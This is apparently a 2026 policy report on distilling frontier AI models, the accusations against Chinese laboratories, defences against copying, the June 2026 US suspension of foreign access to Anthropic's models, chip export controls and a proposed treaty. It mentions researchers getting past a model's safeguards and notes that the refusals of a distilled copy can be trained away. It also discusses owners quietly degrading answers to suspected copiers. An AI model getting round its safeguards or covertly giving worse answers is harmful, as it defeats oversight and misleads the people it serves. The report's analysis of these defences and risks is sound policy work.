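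In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. Epoch AI guessed that distillation cuts the compute a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. A fourfold saving would shrink a tenfold disadvantage to two and a half times. Savings on a narrow skill can be far larger. Without distillation, a developer would need roughly hundreds of times more compute for initial training to match models distilled from R1 on MATH, but only several times more to match them on GPQA. Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy, and warns that distilled models may do well on popular benchmarks and worse elsewhere.

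Two measurements from later in 2026 are less favourable to copiers. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) tested a student model with fewer than a billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. Training closed 92 per cent of the gap between the student and its teacher in the length of their summaries, but only 12 per cent of the gap in faithfulness to the original text. This resembles the pattern of 2023, though results from such a small student are weak evidence of what a large laboratory could do.

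*Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) tested a method in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores them token by token. In nine variations, no outside teacher passed on its ability efficiently, and the students mostly did worse than they would have with their own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had found the opposite, but with a different method. This scoring also requires the teacher's probability for each token, and hosted services don't reveal enough for that.

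Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, argues that distillation matters less than it used to. Lambert, who trains open models, thinks it is most useful when a model has little skill in a field, because a first batch of good answers gives it a starting point for further training. Most of the improvement then comes from that further training, much of it reinforcement learning. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, reaches the same view from experience at Zyphra, an AI company that distils other firms' models. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because the student model has to generate its own attempts instead of using the teacher's.

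The gain from distillation also depends on the skill of the developers using it. Lambert's earlier Interconnects essay, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, notes that answers from a good teacher model sometimes make the student model worse, for reasons that researchers have to work out case by case. Distillation, like a shipment of chips, therefore adds most to the capability of a rival that already has a strong AI industry.

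### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Most of the exchanges targeted coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories did this without the access that a sharing pledge would grant.

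OpenAI and Google reported similar attempts. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the Washington think tank IAPS, notes that OpenAI had also named DeepSeek. In September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI) as well as the three companies Anthropic had named. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, and they called distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

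China's Ministry of Commerce rejected this on 9 September. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry's spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. It is hard to dispute that distillation is common. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) quotes Elon Musk's court testimony that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies", and Musk's own xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. But the American complaint also concerns fraudulent accounts and breaches of contract, which the technique's popularity doesn't excuse.

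People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms and data. Toner also thinks it is unlikely to be the main factor.

Anthropic's figures give mixed evidence on how much capability passes through paid access. Lambert estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot together could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. For comparison, Olmo 3, an open American model, used 20 billion tokens at a similar stage of training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were negligible by this standard, but Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek makes some of China's most powerful models. It may have collected more from other American companies.

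Some of the advisory's claims are also hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1, so it can only have helped later versions. They also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably arrived too late to have had any effect. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) dates Kimi K3's announcement to 16 July 2026, only weeks after Fable 5's release.

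Training the same model twice, with and without the American answers, would settle the argument, but only the accused companies can do that. They have an interest in the measured effect being small, while Anthropic, which favours strict export controls, has an interest in it being large. The laboratories would probably survive the loss of American answers. According to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, the loss would likely be a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories that lack the data of a large technology company.

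A distilled model is sometimes as good as the original, or better. In April 2026 the White House stated that distilled models do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true, and cites the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. A distilled model can overtake the original if its owner adds enough further training, but distillation then accounts for only part of its capability.

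### Defences and what they cost honest users

The simplest defence is to show users less, and several leading companies hide their models' full reasoning, displaying only a summary or nothing. This makes it harder for a doctor to check how the model reached a diagnosis, and some capability still passes through. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found that student models still learned something useful from the summaries that commercial models display.

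The owner can also change the answers. Allouah and colleagues treat this as a game between the owner and the copier. Let v be the value of an answer for training a student model. The owner's best defence is to make more valuable answers less likely. To do this, the owner multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(−λv), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. A larger λ means a stronger defence. The copier's best reply is to weight each answer it receives in proportion to e^(ηv) during training, where a larger η means a stronger preference for valuable answers.

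Suppose a model answers a question half the time with a careful explanation (v = 1) and half the time with a bare result (v = 0). With λ at 1, the explanation appears only 27 per cent of the time. A copier with η at 1 can restore the half-and-half mix in its training data by giving each explanation 2.7 times as much weight. A patient who asks once can't make that correction and gets the bare result 73 per cent of the time. In this example the defence harms the honest user more than the copier, who mainly has to buy more answers.

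The experiments, on school and competition mathematics, gave similar results. Against the best existing defences, student models that concentrated on the most useful answers were about 50 per cent more accurate than those that treated all answers alike. On one test, the strongest defence made answers take about 2.9 times as long to generate. A faster defence designed by Allouah and colleagues made them take 1.6 times as long and kept the reasoning more readable. *DistillGuard* (2026) compared several defences that alter a model's output and also found them generally insufficient.

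A single question from someone trying to copy a model looks like anyone else's. Owners therefore look for patterns across many questions and accounts, and block suspicious accounts. Toner warns that this will also catch legitimate customers. Suppose 100 of 100,000 accounts belong to copiers, and a detector catches 95 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 95 copiers and 999 honest customers.

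How the owner treats those 999 matters a good deal for a sharing pledge. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to alter their models' responses subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the copier gains less. A hospital flagged by mistake could then receive worse medical advice without knowing it. The recipient's government would also find it hard to tell whether the leader was keeping its promise, because a slightly worse answer is much harder to prove than a missing shipment of medicine. Open refusal would be safer for patients and easier to verify, though a copier would then know that the owner had noticed.

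### Using the model without copying it

A recipient can also gain capability by using the model as any customer would. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write, analyse and improve its own software. Programmers at AI laboratories and at banks make many of the same requests, and software that divides a calculation among thousands of chips can be used to forecast the weather or to train a rival model.

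How much this helps depends on the share of AI research that the model can take over. If it does a share s of the work in almost no time, and people do the rest at their old speed, the research goes at most 1/(1−s) times as fast. A model that does a fifth of the work makes research up to 1.25 times as fast, one that does half makes it up to twice as fast, and one that does nine-tenths makes it up to ten times as fast. A rental contract that is fairly harmless one year could therefore become dangerous a few years later.

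In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that AI's contribution to research at frontier companies was perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected this to change within a few years. Models have improved considerably since then. Access to chips limits how much a rented model can speed up research, because AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, and the model can write the code for an experiment but doesn't come with the machines to run it. The leader can also use more copies of better models, so its lead may grow even as the recipient speeds up. This is somewhat reassuring if the leader wants to stay ahead, but less so if it fears the recipient reaching a fixed threshold, such as the ability to design a pathogen.

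Distillation and direct use can reinforce each other. Wildeford observes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that a copied model gives the copier a better starting point for developing the next one. The copier can also use the copied model to continue this research after the leader has closed its account.

Cybersecurity raises a similar difficulty, even when no AI research is involved. A hospital may ask a model to find flaws in its software so that it can repair them. An intruder who has obtained the same software would make the same request, and the model's owner often can't tell which one is asking. Refusing both leaves the hospital exposed. The owner could check who is responsible for the software before answering, but a rival's government might be responsible for a lot of software, and could use the flaws it learned about in a widely sold program to attack others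 who run it.

### Narrow, older, slower and supervised services

Most of the restrictions below come from *Sharing the AI Windfall*, where Justen proposed them without testing how well they work.

| Restriction | What it withholds | What honest users lose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tool, such as one that reads medical scans | General reasoning, coding and AI research | Help with anything outside the task | Easy to copy |
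| Older model | The newest skills | Better answers to hard questions | May still be a good teacher |
| Limits on speed or volume | Large-scale use | Nationwide services and long tasks | Copying may need fewer answers than ordinary use |
| Monitoring | Undetected misuse | Privacy | Much harmful use looks ordinary |
| Output filters | Answers the owner considers dangerous | Some legitimate medical and security research | Harmless answers can add up to a harmful project |

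Monitoring is least useful with rival countries, the recipients that most need watching. Ministries and hospitals would send their questions, and some of their records, to a foreign power's computers. A friendly country might accept this under a privacy agreement, but a rival would probably keep its important work off the service and so lose much of the benefit the leader had promised.

Filters stop some misuse of the hosted model, but a model distilled from it may not have the same protections. Anthropic warns that copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's outputs picked up some of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Both can be right, because even if a copy inherits the refusals, whoever made it has its weights and can train the refusals away.

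If 100,000 doctors each asked 20 questions a day, they would generate two million exchanges daily and within a week would pass the 13 million that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax. No cap on volume could allow the doctors' use and prevent MiniMax's. But a model trained on the doctors' answers would learn mostly medicine, so it is better to limit the subject of the questions than their number.

Offering rivals only an older model protects the leader less than the model's age suggests. Lambert reports that the newest and strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that a smaller one can work better. An old model may also be of little benefit to a rival. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. If the leader hosts a model older than that for a rival, the rival could download something comparable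 and would gain little except the use of the leader's chips. The offer becomes more valuable if the leader keeps its best systems to itself, because even its old models may then be ahead of anything the public can get.

Narrow tools are the most promising of the five, although the evidence suggests they are the easiest to copy. A recipient that distilled a scan-reading service would have only a scan reader. The recipient could keep diagnosing patients if the leader cut off access, a risk that became more concrete when foreign access was suspended in June 2026. The leader would lose some leverage and perhaps some income, but the copy would not write code or plan an attack. The task itself must still be harmless, which rules out a tool that designs molecules. Narrow tools also lack much of what makes general AI valuable. A hospital needs help with staffing, drug supplies and research as well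 as scans, and each task the leader adds brings the service closer to the general model it was trying to withhold.

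## Decisions of 2025 and 2026 on foreign access to AI models and chips

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one AI model in two versions. Fable 5, which anyone could use, had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that blocked requests for help with dangerous hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations, which used it to defend software against attack. Three days later the US government barred all foreigners from both versions, but it had lifted the ban by the end of the month.

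A leader that had promised to share a hosted model could easily face the same choice, at equally short notice.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, in a letter from the Commerce Department, which administers most export controls. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone and left its older models running.

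The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the weakness was too narrow to justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and warned that the same standard would stop almost every new release in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to require a transparent process for doing so.

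On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government was willing to trust particular users before it trusted the safeguards.

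Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) describes his letter, which Reuters saw. In it, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report any malicious activity. He kept the right to require licences again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also offered government testers earlier access to new models, and staff and computing power for joint research. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

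It came back with a new safeguard that, by Anthropic's account, closed the reported gap in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests in ordinary programming. When the safeguard blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to an older model. Honest users therefore know when they are getting a weaker answer, but they would not know about the quiet alterations meant to hinder distillation.

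### Security scare or quarrel

The government reportedly acted because it feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would misuse powerful models. On this view, it cut access because Fable 5's safeguards looked too weak to separate useful work from dangerous work, and restored access once Anthropic had strengthened them. The dates fit this account, since the order followed the Amazon report and ended after the Commerce Department's own AI testers had examined the new safeguard. The government also asked OpenAI, which had no part in Anthropic's disputes, to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced this the same day Mythos 5 partly returned.

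Some of Anthropic's evidence fits less well. The company found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do what the Amazon report had described. If so, a Chinese model could supply everything that the order denied to a Chinese intelligence officer. Anthropic also says the government's testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to argue that the repair made the difference. But the company has an interest in downplaying the weakness, and the government has not published its own assessment.

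The other explanation for the June order is a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which prevented contractors from using its AI in their military work. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) connects the order to this dispute and stresses that the government never explained the order. However, the dispute doesn't easily explain why the order ended after 18 days, because the reported terms for ending it deal with security, and nothing in them suggests that Anthropic gave way on surveillance or weapons.

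Security fears probably explain the timing of the ban, and the quarrel may explain some of its severity. Anthropic received a binding order with immediate effect, while OpenAI received a request. But the quarrel may not be the reason for this difference, since OpenAI had not yet launched its model and could wait. The government was also improvising, as President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary testing of new models only ten days before the ban.

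A recipient's options depend on which explanation is right. If a leader suspends a service over a security scare, the recipient can reduce the risk by accepting more supervision, but it can do nothing about a quarrel between the leader's government and one of the leader's own companies.

### How foreign users reacted

Most of the foreigners who lost lawful access were in friendly or neutral countries, because Anthropic did not sell Claude in China. Canada's government had gained access to Mythos only that month. According to *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026), Canadians took the ban as a sign that relying on American technology is risky and that middle powers need guaranteed access to foreign models. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called it a "massive wake-up call". Cohere gains from such worries because it sells an alternative to American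 models, but the worries may still be reasonable.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm warned that a company's software might be sending requests to a barred model without anyone noticing. Even an American company could break the rules by letting a foreign employee use a tool that uses the model. The firm advised clients to find everywhere they used frontier models and to prepare for controls on others.

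A customer that follows this advice and keeps a substitute ready will suffer less from the next suspension, so the leader's threat to withdraw the service will be less effective.

The order did not distinguish between harmless and dangerous uses. A hospital using Fable 5 to summarise patients' records lost access, as did anyone using it to attack the hospital's network. The government would have had much less reason to act against a narrow tool for reading scans. Foreign users kept access to Anthropic's older models throughout, so Anthropic could have honoured a pledge to share a slightly outdated model in June 2026, but not a pledge to share its best one.

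### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began selecting users before the government did. In April 2026 it decided that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the partners.

Much of the benefit reaches people who never use the model. If a partner discovers a flaw in an operating system that runs on a billion computers and sends out a repair, users everywhere become safer, including those in a rival state. A skilled attacker can still work out the flaw from the repair, by comparing the old and new versions, and attack computers that have not been updated. But the repair does not show the attacker how to find other flaws.

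Repaired software is thus a consumption benefit that a leader could share widely while keeping the model to itself. But it helps only people who use the software that the partners choose to examine. A country whose hospitals run on locally written programs would need someone with access to the model to check them, and might not want to show a foreign power the code. A government with access could also keep a flaw it finds secret and use it for spying.

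Foreign partners had to wait longer than American ones after the June suspension. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations and was still discussing with the government access for other partners at home and abroad. Critics also called the government's choice of "trusted" organisations unfair and opaque.

### From rationing chips to promoting them

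A company can switch off a hosted model within hours, but it can't easily disable chips it has already shipped. The United States has therefore tried to decide in advance which countries may buy chips.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule on exports of advanced chips and AI models. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries, about 120 of them, were each limited to the equivalent of roughly 50,000 top-end chips up to 2027, though companies that met security standards could buy more. American cloud companies with the broadest approval had to keep at least half of their computing power at home and could place no more than 7 per cent in any one of those 120 countries.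 The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models.

These ceilings would have limited capability so that no recipient gained enough to become dangerous, and the 7 per cent limit would have reduced the loss if a host government seized a data centre. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule. It said the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The second objection applies to any sharing scheme that openly ranks recipients by how much the leader trusts them.

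In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies offer foreign buyers packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications for fields such as healthcare and farming, and the government can help finance them. The ordinary export rules still apply. The program aims to get other countries to build on American technology instead of Chinese technology, so it sells capability and consumption benefits together. A country leading in AI that wanted to separate them could offer the applications and host the rest at home.

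The Gulf states wanted the chips themselves. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, where American companies would operate much of the computing power. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, or their equivalent, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Misuse is easier to detect when American companies operate the chips, but the data centres are still in foreign countries.

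### Chips that China would not let in

US policy on selling chips to China changed repeatedly in 2025. Nvidia had designed a weakened chip, the H20, to comply with earlier export limits. The Trump administration stopped its sale to China in April and allowed it again in July. In December, Trump also allowed sales of the H200, which has roughly six times the H20's performance according to Euronews (2026). The US government would take 25 per cent of the proceeds.

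Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* describes the White House's reasoning that restrictions on the H20 had shielded Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei from competition. Officials hoped that China would accept a better chip, which would win market share for American companies and keep Chinese developers working to American standards. This argument accepts that some advanced computing technology will reach China now in order to slow the development of China's own chip industry.

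From January 2026 the Commerce Department judged each application to sell AI chips to China separately. Sellers had to show that the sales would not cause shortages for American customers, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers, and that independent testers in the United States had checked the chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licensing records that a House committee released in November. By May the department had approved about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that companies had applied to sell. An H200 can draw 700 watts, so the approved chips would need more than 600 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is enough for one of the world's largest data centres. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

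Commercial and political pressure may have weakened the screening. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the official in charge of export licensing pressed staff to approve sales faster.

The Chinese government proved a bigger obstacle than American licensing. It admitted the first deliveries in August 2026, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a Reuters report. On 17 November Nvidia said, without explaining why, that it was no longer shipping licensed chips to China, after selling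 $2.4 billion worth of them there in the previous quarter.

If the 25 per cent charge applied to the full $2.4 billion, it raised about $600 million, which is very little for the US government. AI chips can also quickly strengthen a rival, so the reasoning in *Trade in War* would favour banning their sale. The case for selling them therefore depended on keeping China reliant on American supplies. But a recipient may turn down something valuable if accepting it would give the leader more control. Beijing understood that the case for sales rested on its reliance, and it had seen Washington ban a chip and allow it again within three months. It preferred to create demand for Chinese chips, even though its companies were short of computing power.

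Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries instead of importing them. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, which the United States does not let China buy, and an export lawyer thinks some of this training may have happened abroad. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences for advanced chips bound for overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies in restricted countries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) describes a separate provision on chip transfers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which exempts qualifying American companies that file reports. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could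 reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, although Nvidia expects other customers to make up the difference.

As of early December 2026, China still cannot lawfully buy Blackwell chips. It can buy H200s under licence, but Nvidia is not shipping them and Beijing is letting few in. The rule on overseas data centres takes effect in mid-February 2027, 90 days after its release.

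### Sharing computing power with limits

A leader might still want to give a recipient enough computing power to run medical or educational software but not enough to train a frontier model. Some ways of doing this are in use, and others have only been proposed.

| Method | What it could prevent | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting the chips in the leader's country | Seizure, and use after the contract ends | Yes |
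| Checking customers and what they run | Use by barred companies, and secret training runs | Customer checks do, but reliable checks on what customers run are less developed |
| Checking where chips are | Undetected smuggling | Yes, as optional software for some Nvidia chips |
| Selling weakened chips | Fast training | Yes, the H20 |
| Locking chips into small groups | Large training runs | No, only as a proposal |

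A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips. In a location check, a trusted computer at a known address sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. Several such computers can narrow down the position. The check doesn't reveal who is using the chip or for what, so a chip in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese laboratory were renting it to train a model.

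Limits on training rely on the fact that thousands of chips must exchange results continuously at high speed to train a large model, while small groups of chips can each run a finished model for different users. A manufacturer could therefore lock each chip so that it exchanges data quickly only with the same few chips. A country could have thousands of these groups, enough to serve all its hospitals, but could not easily combine them to train a large model. The country might break the locks or develop training methods that need less communication between chips, so the limit would probably delay a capable rival rather than stop it.

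The H20, a weakened Nvidia chip, calculates at about a seventh of the speed of the H100, the company's standard chip of the same generation, but it moves data in and out of memory slightly faster. This makes it much better suited to running models than to training them from scratch. However, much of the work in reinforcement learning consists of running the model. As developers rely more on this kind of training, chips that are good for running models become more useful for improving them.

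### MIRI's treaty to preserve existing uses

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, believes that superintelligence built with anything like present methods could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, four MIRI researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous development everywhere while people keep using today's AI. No country would keep a growing lead, and the researchers accept that the United States would give up its own.

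The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The limit is this low so that a hidden cluster would need to be much larger to break the ban quickly. By a rough calculation, 16 of these chips running at half their top speed would take about a week to reach 10²² calculations and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

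The monitored chips could keep running existing models, and the treaty would exempt safe, specialised AI such as self-driving cars. Access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses would be one incentive for other countries to join. The arrangement resembles O'Keefe's bargain, except that the leading states would accept the limits on development themselves.

Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, because remote attestation, a way to verify from a distance what software a chip is running, is still at an early stage. The treaty would also have to restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the number of calculations needed for a given level of ability to a third of the previous year's number. At that rate, a permitted run of 10²⁴ calculations would achieve in two years what takes nine times as many today. Scher and colleagues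 suggest interviews and whistleblower protection to check that researchers are complying.

Scher and colleagues' separation of existing uses from new development works only if existing models are safe to run. They acknowledge that if a finished model could cause catastrophic harm, the treaty would have to control its use as well as its training, which would require more invasive inspection. Seven months after they published the proposal, the US government treated access to a finished model as a national security risk. A treaty negotiated now would have to specify which existing models anyone may run and which need supervision.
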